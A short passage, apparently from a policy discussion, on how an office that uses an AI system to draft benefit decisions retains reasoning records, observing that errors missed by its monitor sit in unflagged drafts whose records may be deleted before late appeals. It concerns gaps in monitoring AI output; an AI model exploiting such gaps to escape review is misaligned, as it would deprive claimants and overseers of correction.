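The office might keep the reasoning text for flagged drafts until the deadline for appeals has passed and delete the rest as soon as the law allows. But the errors the monitor missed are all in the unflagged drafts. If a claimant affected by one of these errors appeals late, the payslips in her case file will still show that the decision was wrong, but the office may no longer be able to find out why the system made the mistake or who else it affected.
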